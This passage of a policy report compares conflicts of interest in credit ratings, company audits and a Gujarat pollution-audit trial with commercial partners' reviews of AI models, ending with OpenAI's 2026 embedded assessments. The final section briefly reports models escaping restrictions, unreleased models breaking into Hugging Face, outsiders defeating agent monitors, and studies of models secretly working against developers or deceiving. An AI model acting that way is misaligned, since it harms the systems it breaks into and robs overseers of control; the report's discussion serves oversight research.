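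The agency also gave AAA ratings to CDOs that met only its own standard for AA. These made up 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs before April 2007. Griffin and Tang calculated that, with both problems combined, the average AAA tranche had the protection of a BBB tranche.

Pressure to win business may explain some of this. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments with different financial incentives at a single agency. The department that issued the ratings used more favourable and less realistic assumptions than the one that monitored CDOs afterwards. The CDOs for which it used the most favourable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded.

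An AI developer's reviewers have at least as much discretion as rating agencies. They could borrow from this research by recording what the tests alone would imply under rules written in advance, along with each departure and the reason for it. If nearly all the departures favour release, the reviewers have a problem, even if each departure sounds reasonable.

### When the agency's owner also owns the borrower

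The nearest parallel to Microsoft's position involves the agencies' shareholders. Moody's was a division of the business-information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Two investment companies became its largest long-term shareholders. From 2001 to 2010, Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway owned 16.4% of Moody's on average, and Davis Selected Advisors owned 6.9%. Both also held shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated, so a generous rating could benefit them by lowering those companies' borrowing costs.

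Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2017), in *Large shareholders and credit ratings*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of these companies more favourably than S&P and Fitch did. Their 2015 draft, *Does it matter who owns Moody’s?*, sets out the method and figures in detail. It covers 9,550 new bonds that 972 companies issued from 2001 to 2010. The researchers treated a bond as related to Moody's if it passed two tests:

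- An investor had owned at least 5% of Moody's for the previous three years. Only Berkshire and Davis qualified.
- The company issuing the bond had made up at least 0.25% of that investor's portfolio in each of the past four quarters.

This gave them 927 related bonds. They subtracted Moody's rating from S&P's for every bond, then checked whether the gap differed for related bonds. They allowed for the company's size, debts and industry, among other things.

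Relative to S&P, Moody's rated related bonds 0.467 of a notch higher than other bonds. A notch is the smallest step on the rating scale, such as from A to A+, so the effect was roughly the same as raising every second related bond by one notch. S&P was no harsher on related bonds than on others, so the gap came from Moody's.

The bias also grew with the shareholders' interest. It was 0.59 of a notch for companies in Berkshire's portfolio, 0.45 for those in Davis's, and 0.73 for the tenth of companies in which the two held the largest stakes. Investors who owned 5% of Moody's for less than three years got no significant benefit.

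Moody's was also slower to downgrade related bonds. When it and S&P made the same downgrade within a year of each other, Moody's lagged S&P by 71 days more for related bonds than for others. Only five upgrades in the sample concerned related companies, which is too few to be useful evidence.

Kedia and colleagues estimated that an extra half-notch from Moody's saved the issuer of an average bond about $400,000 a year in interest. Investors accepted the lower return as readily as they did on unrelated bonds that Moody's rated higher than S&P did. Although Berkshire's and Davis's holdings were public, investors apparently didn't correct for the conflict of interest.

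The evidence counts against two innocent explanations for the pattern. Before its listing, Moody's did not favour companies that Berkshire and Davis already held, and it began to do so only once the two were established shareholders in Moody's. This makes it less likely that Berkshire and Moody's were simply both good at recognising sound companies. The researchers also found no sign that Moody's higher ratings went to companies with a lower estimated risk of default, as they should have if sharing an owner had given Moody's better information.

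The study can't show that investors lost money, because none of the new related bonds defaulted within two years. Its estimate may also include some of the effect of fees. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014) found in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* that Moody's became more favourable to issuers in general after its listing, especially to clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. General leniency would cancel out, because the later study compared related bonds with others from the same years. But if Berkshire owned companies that paid Moody's unusually high fees, those fees could account for part of the half-notch. Ownership is still the more likely cause of most of it, because the bias increased with the size of the shareholders' stakes.

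Moody's told the Financial Times that ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings. In April 2009, it cut Berkshire's own rating two notches, from the top rating to Aa2 (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*), which shows that it was willing to embarrass its largest shareholder at least once. But the downgrade is compatible with a small average bias, and downgrading Buffett's own company was bound to attract more attention than a half-notch difference on another company's bond. A later study, *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, used a different method to estimate what ratings Berkshire's companies would have received without the connection, and again found persistent inflation.

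Nobody has shown that Berkshire or Davis asked for anything. Rajgopal told Emory Business that the study didn't prove deliberate favouritism, "but there's a lot of statistical smoke". An analyst would not have needed instructions, because the shareholders' main holdings were public and the company seeking a rating had a strong incentive to mention them. Former employees told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that Moody's had rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options.

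Microsoft was more directly involved in the joint board's review than Berkshire was in Moody's ratings, because its own people took part. It was also a long-term shareholder with a large stake, the conditions under which the bias at Moody's was strongest. Half a notch matters only to a company near a rating boundary, but a bias of that size could decide a close call about a release. It would also be almost impossible to detect. Researchers found the bias at Moody's by comparing thousands of its ratings with a competitor's ratings of the same bonds, while the joint board is known to have reviewed only a few models, and no second board judged them.

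### Whether a third agency helped

Politicians and regulators have often hoped that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, whose share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could check whether Moody's and S&P produced better ratings where competition was stronger.

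The two older agencies' ratings got worse in industries where Fitch gained market share. They rose and became less closely related to the returns that investors demanded. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies that S&P rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

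Hard-to-predict defaults in the industries where Fitch grew probably don't explain the result, because companies' accounts predicted default just as well there as elsewhere. One likely cause is that an agency facing more competition expects to earn less from its reputation in future, and so has less reason to protect it. The result may not apply to every kind of rating. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which studied ratings of governments, found that competition weakened any tendency to inflate them.

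The effect of adding a reviewer also depends on how its opinion counts. Until July 2005, an important bond index run by Lehman Brothers used the lower of Moody's and S&P's ratings, so a bond counted as investment grade only if both agencies rated it that way. The index then switched to the middle of three ratings, including Fitch's, so a bond that one of the older agencies rated as junk could still qualify if the other agency and Fitch rated it investment grade.

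### The agencies' defence that reputation restrains them

The agencies' main defense is that selling good ratings would be foolish, because a rating is worth paying for only while investors believe it. Becker and Milbourn quote S&P's claim in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues". The argument has some force, since S&P did not raise its ratings across the board when it began charging issuers, and the bias on ordinary corporate bonds was small in both the payment and ownership studies.

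Reputation is a weak check on rating agencies when their mistakes take years to emerge. Defaults are rare, and a bond may default long after its issuer paid for the rating and the analyst collected a bonus. Enron and WorldCom kept high ratings until a few days before they filed for bankruptcy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation*. Meanwhile, Moody's annual revenue grew from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, the period in which Becker and Milbourn found that ratings got worse.

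Customers may also keep buying ratings they don't trust. The legal scholar Frank Partnoy, whose argument Kedia and colleagues summarise, thinks agencies prosper whether or not their ratings are accurate, because regulations require investors to use them. New agencies had trouble competing because they needed official recognition. The British agency IBCA reportedly spent nine years seeking full recognition in the United States before it merged with Fitch in 1997. In 2010, after the CDO ratings had collapsed, Moody's and S&P still had more than two million ratings outstanding between them, compared with about half a million for Fitch.

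S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the agencies, had found no evidence that S&P lowered its standards to please issuers. But a Senate report later blamed the agencies' errors partly on conflicts of interest, and SEC staff later reached a similar conclusion, according to the SEC's *Statement on the Removal of References to Credit Ratings from Regulation M*.

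Concern for its reputation probably restrains a commercial partner most when ordinary users notice a model's faults, as they did with Bing Chat. A model that makes a rare catastrophe slightly more likely could sell well for years without harming the reputation of anyone who approved it. If governments required a safety approval before sale, Partnoy's problem could also arise, because developers would need the approval even if nobody trusted it.

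### European limits on shareholders

Regulators worried about who owned rating agencies long before the study of Moody's. In 1984 Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy Duff & Phelps, then the fourth-largest agency. The Federal Reserve ruled that Duff & Phelps would have to stop publishing ratings if the sale went ahead, because the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers. But in 2011 the SEC found that two of the larger agencies had no specific policy for dealing with issuers that were also significant shareholders.

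The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013) set numerical limits. The percentages refer to shares or voting rights.

| Situation | What the agency or investor must do |
|---|---|
| An investor with 10% or more of the agency also has 10% or more of the rated company, or sits on its board | The agency may not issue a new rating, and must disclose the conflict if a rating already exists |
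| The rated company itself has 10% or more of the agency | The same |
| An investor with 5% or more of the agency also has 5% or more of the rated company, or sits on its board | The agency must disclose that the conflict may affect an existing rating |
| An investor has 5% or more of one agency | The investor may not have 5% or more of an unconnected agency |

The limits also cover anyone with significant influence over the agency, but largely exempt diversified funds. Under the same regulation, an agency's fees may not depend on the rating it gives. An agency may also generally rate re-securitisations, which repackage existing securities, from the same source for only four years before taking a break.

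The European thresholds probably would not have prevented much of the bias at Moody's. Davis held 6.9% of Moody's on average, which was below the level that blocks a rating. Berkshire was above it, but the ban would have applied only where Berkshire also had 10% of the rated company or a seat on its board. Kedia and colleagues measured how much a company mattered to the investor's portfolio, which can be a great deal even if the investor owns only a few percent of a very large company. At 5% the rules rely on disclosure, which did little good in the coin-jar experiments. The data on Moody's end in 2010, so they can't be used to tell whether the European limits have made ratings more accurate.

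Even these fairly loose limits would, if applied to AI, bar Microsoft from judging OpenAI's models, and Amazon and Google from judging Claude, because each owns more than 10% of the developer, according to the last published figures.

### The American plan to assign agencies

After the crisis, Congress also considered stopping issuers from choosing their rating agency. Senator Al Franken proposed that an independent body assign an agency to each new CDO or similar product, so that a strict agency would have no reason to fear losing its next job to a lenient one. According to the law firm Chapman, the final law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, required the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system unless it found a better alternative.

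According to the law firm Orrick's summary, the SEC's December 2012 report compared an assignment system with changes to an existing SEC programme and new ways of paying agencies, then recommended a roundtable discussion. Inside Mortgage Finance's *SEC Report Reveals Doubts About Franken Credit Rating Proposal, Wants More Study* (2012) reported that the staff wanted more research before deciding. The SEC never put an assignment system into force.

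American regulators have relied on milder measures instead. In a 2020 speech, Jessica Kane of the SEC described an approach based on disclosure, internal controls and competition between agencies. Kane (2020) also pointed out that the law forbids the SEC to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods used to produce them. The SEC can still examine the agencies every year and must publish a summary of its findings. Its *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* page lists the latest staff report, from April 2026.

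Assigning agencies to issuers would have dealt with ratings shopping better than with the other sources of bias. The issuer could still have paid the fee, but it couldn't have used its next contract as a reward. An agency might also have become careless if it received work regardless of its performance, so the assigning body would have had to track the accuracy of its ratings. Assignment wouldn't have prevented ownership conflicts unless that body also checked who owned the agency. Moody's, for example, could have been assigned a bond from one of Berkshire's companies. Because the SEC was cautious, these questions remain untested for ratings, although economists have tried assignment in a field experiment with auditors.

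## Company audits and a field experiment on who pays the auditor

A company usually chooses and pays the auditor who judges it, just as a bond issuer chooses and pays its rating agency. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, knew of no market where someone else chose and paid the auditor, so they set one up among factories in western India and measured what changed. Most of what people know about the problem, though, comes from audits of company accounts.

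A company's managers prepare its accounts. The auditor tests a sample of the underlying records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly under the accounting rules. At most large American companies, the auditor also judges the internal controls, the procedures for catching errors and fraud. A clean opinion doesn't mean the company is a good investment or that the accounts contain no mistakes.

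There are practical reasons for the company to pay for its own audit. The auditor needs access to its books and staff, and no single shareholder wants to pay for a check that benefits all the others. Honest companies also want an audit because it helps them borrow and sell shares on better terms. But the managers who write the accounts often had the main say in hiring the auditor.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

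Enron, a Texas energy trader, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into partnerships that it treated as separate companies. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was then one of the five largest accounting firms. According to a July 2002 US Senate report on Enron's directors, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which about $25 million was for the audit and $27 million for consulting.

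Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, and Enron called the combination "an integrated audit". Andersen had charged $5.7 million for advice on two groups of the partnerships, so its auditors had to judge deals their colleagues had helped design. Most of Enron's directors found this reassuring. None of the audit committee members whom the Senate staff interviewed had ever telephoned Andersen. When a senator asked the committee's chair, Robert Jaedicke, whether he had ever known an auditor to admit being too close to management, he answered that they "would not last very long if they did that".

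David Duncan, the Andersen partner in charge of the Enron account, stood to lose far more than the firm did if Enron left. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, argued that Enron's fees could not have swayed a $10 billion organisation because they were "a fraction of 1 percent" of the total, the magazine CFO reported. His figure was right, but it measured Enron's importance to the firm, not to Duncan. The same difference may exist inside a commercial partner, where one executive's sales targets can depend on a model that hardly affects the whole company's profits.

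Andersen did have a second reviewer, Carl Bass of its Professional Standards Group, whose specialists advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*, he objected in a series of emails to the way Enron recorded income on some deals and used its own shares to back others. At Andersen's trial, a colleague testified that Bass and another specialist had rejected Enron's plan to cover the losses of two failing entities with the gains of others, and that Duncan's team disregarded the specialists (Fox News' *Andersen partner Duncan pushed the rules*).

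Enron complained that Carl Bass was "too rule-oriented". An Andersen executive wrote "Client sees need to replace Carl" in a note quoted in Fox News' *Andersen whistleblower was removed*. Andersen took him off Enron work in March 2001. Enron's directors told Senate staff they hadn't known.

Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. Andersen suffered much more from its lost reputation than the rating agencies did after 2008, but the risk of that hadn't made Duncan's team listen to Bass.

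### What Congress changed in 2002

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which President Bush signed in July 2002. Its main rules for auditors of public companies are:

- **Banned services.** An auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other things. Tax advice is still allowed if the client's audit committee approves it.
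- **Partner rotation.** The partner who leads the audit, and the one who reviews it, must leave the account after five years. The firm can stay.
- **Cooling-off periods.** If a client hires someone from the audit team into a senior financial job, the firm generally can't audit that client until a year has passed.
- **Audit committees.** A committee of directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. Its members may not take consulting fees from the company, as one Enron director did to the tune of $493,914 in 2000.
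- **An inspector.** The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the SEC supervises, inspects audit firms and can fine them.

Together these rules deal with most of what went wrong at Enron, but the company still pays the auditor, and its directors can still replace a strict one. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require this.

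The inspector has published a failure rate, which no AI safety review has done. It counts an audit as deficient if the auditor didn't gather enough evidence to support its opinion, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts were wrong (PCAOB, 2026). Of the 64 Deloitte audits that inspectors reviewed in 2025, three were deficient. The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Flook, 2026). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%.

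It's hard to know how much of the fall to believe. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) notes that progress sped up as the rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. Ellis's *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (2026) reports that the inspector has also had its leadership replaced and its budget cut over the past year. These changes had begun by July 2025, so they could have affected that year's inspections. But the inspectors were evidently still looking for faults, since they found them in a third of BDO's audits and, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), in 66% of the brokerage audits they picked.

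Some of the rules are now loosening. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, also plans to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). However, the permanent inspection programme he wants for brokerage auditors by early 2027 would tighten oversight.

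### The American independence rule, applied to a partner's reviewer

Section 210.2-01 of the SEC's regulations determines whether an auditor is independent. The SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* says the rule aims to ensure independence "both in fact and in appearance". Like the IESBA code, its general standard depends on what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude, in this case an investor. The SEC asks four questions when applying this standard. The rule does not bind AI companies, but the questions apply fairly well to a Microsoft employee who reviews an OpenAI model.

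| The SEC's question | A Microsoft employee reviewing an OpenAI model |
|---|---|
| Do the auditor and client have a mutual or conflicting interest? | Yes. Microsoft is a major shareholder and earns revenue from the models |
| Would the auditor be auditing its own work? | Yes, if Microsoft built some of the safeguards or helped prepare the evidence |
| Would the auditor act as the client's manager or employee? | Arguably. Microsoft's investment deals let it take part in "major decisions" |
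| Would the auditor be an advocate for the client? | Probably, since Microsoft promotes OpenAI's models to its own customers |

The reviewer would fail even without these questions. The rule also lists specific ties that disqualify an auditor, including any direct investment in the client by the audit firm, even a single share. The firm's stake is disqualifying even if the employee personally owns no shares, and disclosing it doesn't change that. The rule also forbids most business relationships with a client and any fee that depends on the result of the audit. A share of the revenue from an approved model somewhat resembles such a fee.

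The comparison is unfair to Microsoft in one respect. Investors rely on the auditor's opinion alone, whereas a partner on a joint board may only be able to block a deployment that the developer has approved. OpenAI's own safety staff would also fail the SEC's test. An auditor would probably regard the whole joint board as part of management, which may carry out internal checks as long as nobody presents the result as an independent opinion.

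In 2020 the SEC relaxed parts of the rule but left the general standard unchanged. For example, it exempted more kinds of loan and shortened the period that auditors of newly listed companies have to account for. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) argued that the SEC had ignored extensive evidence that firms weren't complying with the existing rules.

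### Whether consulting fees changed the audit

Since 2001, American companies have had to disclose what they pay their auditors for non-audit work. This let researchers check whether Enron was typical, and two well-known studies from 2002 reached different conclusions.

Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found that companies which paid their auditors relatively more for consulting were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also made larger discretionary adjustments to their profits, a common sign that managers are manipulating the figures. Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam studied companies in financial trouble, whose auditors must decide whether to warn that the business may not survive. They found no significant link between consulting fees and the auditors' willingness to give that warning.

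Both results could be right. If an auditor withholds a public warning that a company may fail, and the company then collapses, investors sue. An auditor who lets a client round its profits up slightly runs much less risk. If this explains the difference, a conflict of interest mainly affects small judgments that nobody can later show to be wrong. However, the first result doesn't prove that fees corrupted anyone, because companies that like to stretch the accounting rules may also buy a lot of consulting.

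### Bias that auditors don't notice

Fee studies can't show whether lenient auditors know they are being lenient. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that professionals are often unaware of how much a conflict has compromised them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010).

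Their first experiment used 139 auditors at one of the four largest firms, who had all recently come from Andersen. Each read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly resolve. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors in the company group approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% in the investor group. The difference is modest, but the auditors were not being paid to please the imaginary client, and the consent form they had just signed had the words "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

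The second experiment put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser for each. After giving their advice, the advisers privately estimated the company's value, and earned extra if they came close to the $14 million set by a panel of professors. Even though this rewarded neutrality, the sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million, a gap of nearly $8 million. When asked how much their role had influenced them, the two sides reported effects that add up to about $1 million.

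How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some hoped for more business from the client. With only 56 advisers and a few dollars at stake, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of pay. But it does suggest that working for one side is enough to produce a bias. That would weaken a common defence of joint reviews, because a Microsoft safety engineer with a fixed salary and no OpenAI shares might still lean towards Microsoft's interest while sincerely believing otherwise.

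According to a summary on Management And Accounting Web, Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued soon after the 2002 Act passed that its heavier penalties were of limited use, because people can't be deterred from a bias they don't know they have.

### The trial in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to commission a pollution audit every year since 1996. The auditor visits the plant three times, measures emissions from its chimney and waste pipe, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards looked good on paper. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

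In practice nobody, including the regulator, trusted the reports. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but taking and analysing the samples properly would have cost a typical textile plant about $800, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a trial that covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, had four parts:

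- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well the auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The more accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

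Late in the second year, the engineers also made unannounced checks at plants under the old system. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pollutants at each plant, one from the auditor and one from an engineer with no reason to distort it.

Under the old system, the auditors' figures were largely made up. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while repeat checks found that 59% did. They also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where only 19% belonged. A reading in that band passes without looking suspiciously good. It may also have been the easiest number to invent, since auditors gave similar readings to some plants that were very clean.

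The table covers all the pollutants together, with percentages calculated from the study's estimates.

| Readings within the legal limit | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditor | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the repeat check | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false passes. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that hired them. The improvement therefore did not come from finding more honest auditors. This strongly supports the National Academies' view that a conflict of interest depends on a person's situation, not their character.

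The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28%. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the plants that polluted most. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose.

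The regulator's enforcement practices explain this pattern. It rarely did much about plants slightly over the limit, but when inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. Only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate report. The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction, because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contribute to it. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank by a third to a half.

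### Which part of the package worked

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each combination would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants, and groups that small would be too small to detect any but very large effects.

There are some clues about two of the parts. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But this was not a randomised comparison, and something else could have changed that January. There is also tentative evidence that auditors working under the old system became more accurate after an unexpected repeat check, presumably because they realised it could happen again.

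The researchers doubt that most of the parts would have worked alone. An auditor who got a higher fee and no checks could simply keep the money. If there were checks but the plants still chose their auditors, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still get more business. If auditors had been randomly assigned but paid the old price, they couldn't have afforded to take the measurements. This reasoning is persuasive, but the trial didn't test it, so anyone who copies only one part of the package can't cite the trial as evidence that it will work.

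Most of the Gujarat auditors' bias disappeared, whereas the advisers in the experiment by Moore and colleagues stayed biased even when paid a fixed fee. Those advisers still worked for a buyer or a seller, while the auditors were paid by neither side of a dispute and knew that somebody might repeat their measurements. Some of the auditors' bias had probably also been deliberate, and so was easier to remove.

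The blogger gulzar05 (2015) thought the comparison with the old system was a straw man, because no one needs an expensive trial to show that independent auditors do better than ones the factory picks and pays. He accepted that the study had created momentum for reform. Most of the world still arranges its audits the old way, which weakens his objection. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system's benefits are $7,300 per plant and its costs $1,300, but warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. They add that two years may be too short to see whether the people doing the repeat checks would start colluding with the auditors.

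Gujarat adopted part of the package in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, so even the regulator's staff can't influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed fee. The guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. In August 2025, India's government issued national rules that also provide for random assignment (Vision IAS, *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, 2025). Policy Circle argues in *Environment Audit Rules 2025* that the country still needs a central pool for the fees, so that plants don't pay their auditors directly.

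Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the safety tests on the same version of the model and compare the results. Random assignment would be harder because far fewer organisations can test a frontier model than the 42 audit firms Gujarat had to draw on in the first year. An assessor also needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of longer than a year for financial audits, where learning a client's books takes a lot of work. Assessors of American AI models also have no legal limit to measure against and no regulator that regularly punishes the worst violations, both of which the Gujarat auditors had.

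## Outside assessors at OpenAI in 2026 and the standards for their independence

No public body assigns assessors to AI developers as Gujarat now does for its factories, so a developer that wants an outside check has to find its own. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company with access to some of its systems and people, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment. Unlike Microsoft, none of the four supplies OpenAI's computing or resells its models, so they are the main alternative so far to review by a commercial partner.

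### From outside tests to work inside the company

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside testers examined whether GPT-5 could work alone on long tasks, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and attack computer systems. Such testers have mostly sent questions to a model from outside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this misses risks that depend on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. For example, a tester might find that a model sometimes tries to escape its restrictions but not learn whether anyone at the company would notice.

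METR, a research group that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4's ability to act on its own, made the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and another group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the assessors couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. METR's October 2026 report on OpenAI's monitoring is further evidence that outsiders with deep access find gaps in a developer's safeguards.

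In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting evaluators permanently. On 12 September, Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support for the idea. Later that month, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide assessors' work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the principles gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish it.

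### What the four assessors examine

Each assessor has a different task. The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Length and results |
|---|---|---|
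| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help OpenAI monitor and debug its training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success at tasks), and later, under a preliminary agreement, its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
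| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report, with a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |

All this work concerns models during training and internal use. That is a sensible place to begin, since unreleased OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. But the work isn't a deployment safety review, because none of the announced tasks is to say whether a particular model may go on sale. OpenAI's executives and directors still decide that.

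An assessor's finding can therefore stop a release only if someone at OpenAI acts on it. That would most likely be the Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a model. Transluce will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can raise concerns with it directly. This could help the committee a good deal, because its part-time members otherwise learn about problems mostly from managers. But OpenAI hasn't committed to holding back a model until an assessor reports, so a six-week study could end after the model is on sale.

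Two months before Apollo Research began its pilot, its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions. Microsoft's reviewers on the joint board, by contrast, had both a formal part in the decision and a financial interest in its outcome.

### Who decides what assessors see

Transluce's staff can examine several OpenAI models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw written reasoning. They also see selected tests, many records of earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI grants or refuses each request. They can appeal a refusal to their contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and the committee. Everyone who hears the appeal works for OpenAI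 or helps oversee it.

Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to describe its working conditions. These rights are probably the most useful safeguard in the published terms, because a company has to be able to defend refusals it knows will become public. By contrast, nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI learned what evidence their joint board had requested but not received.

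Access to staff is more restricted. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its assessors, OpenAI must be involved before they discuss anything of substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The rule could discourage the most worried employees from coming forward. In the disputes over GPT-4, Tasha McCauley heard about Microsoft's test in India from someone who mentioned it after a meeting. Under this rule, an engineer without advance approval would have to let OpenAI know before telling Apollo something similar.

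Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. A fair reason for this is that an engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the report.

### Who decides what the public reads

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that by October both companies had sought considerable control over publication because they feared exposing trade secrets, according to people familiar with the negotiations. One source added that the information a company most wants to protect can also be what a reader needs to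 judge a model's risk.

The terms of the November pilots are a compromise. Transluce and Apollo write their own reports, but OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask it to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information". That phrase is broad, because nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Apollo's terms are narrower in one important way, since OpenAI may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can explain how cuts affect their conclusions.

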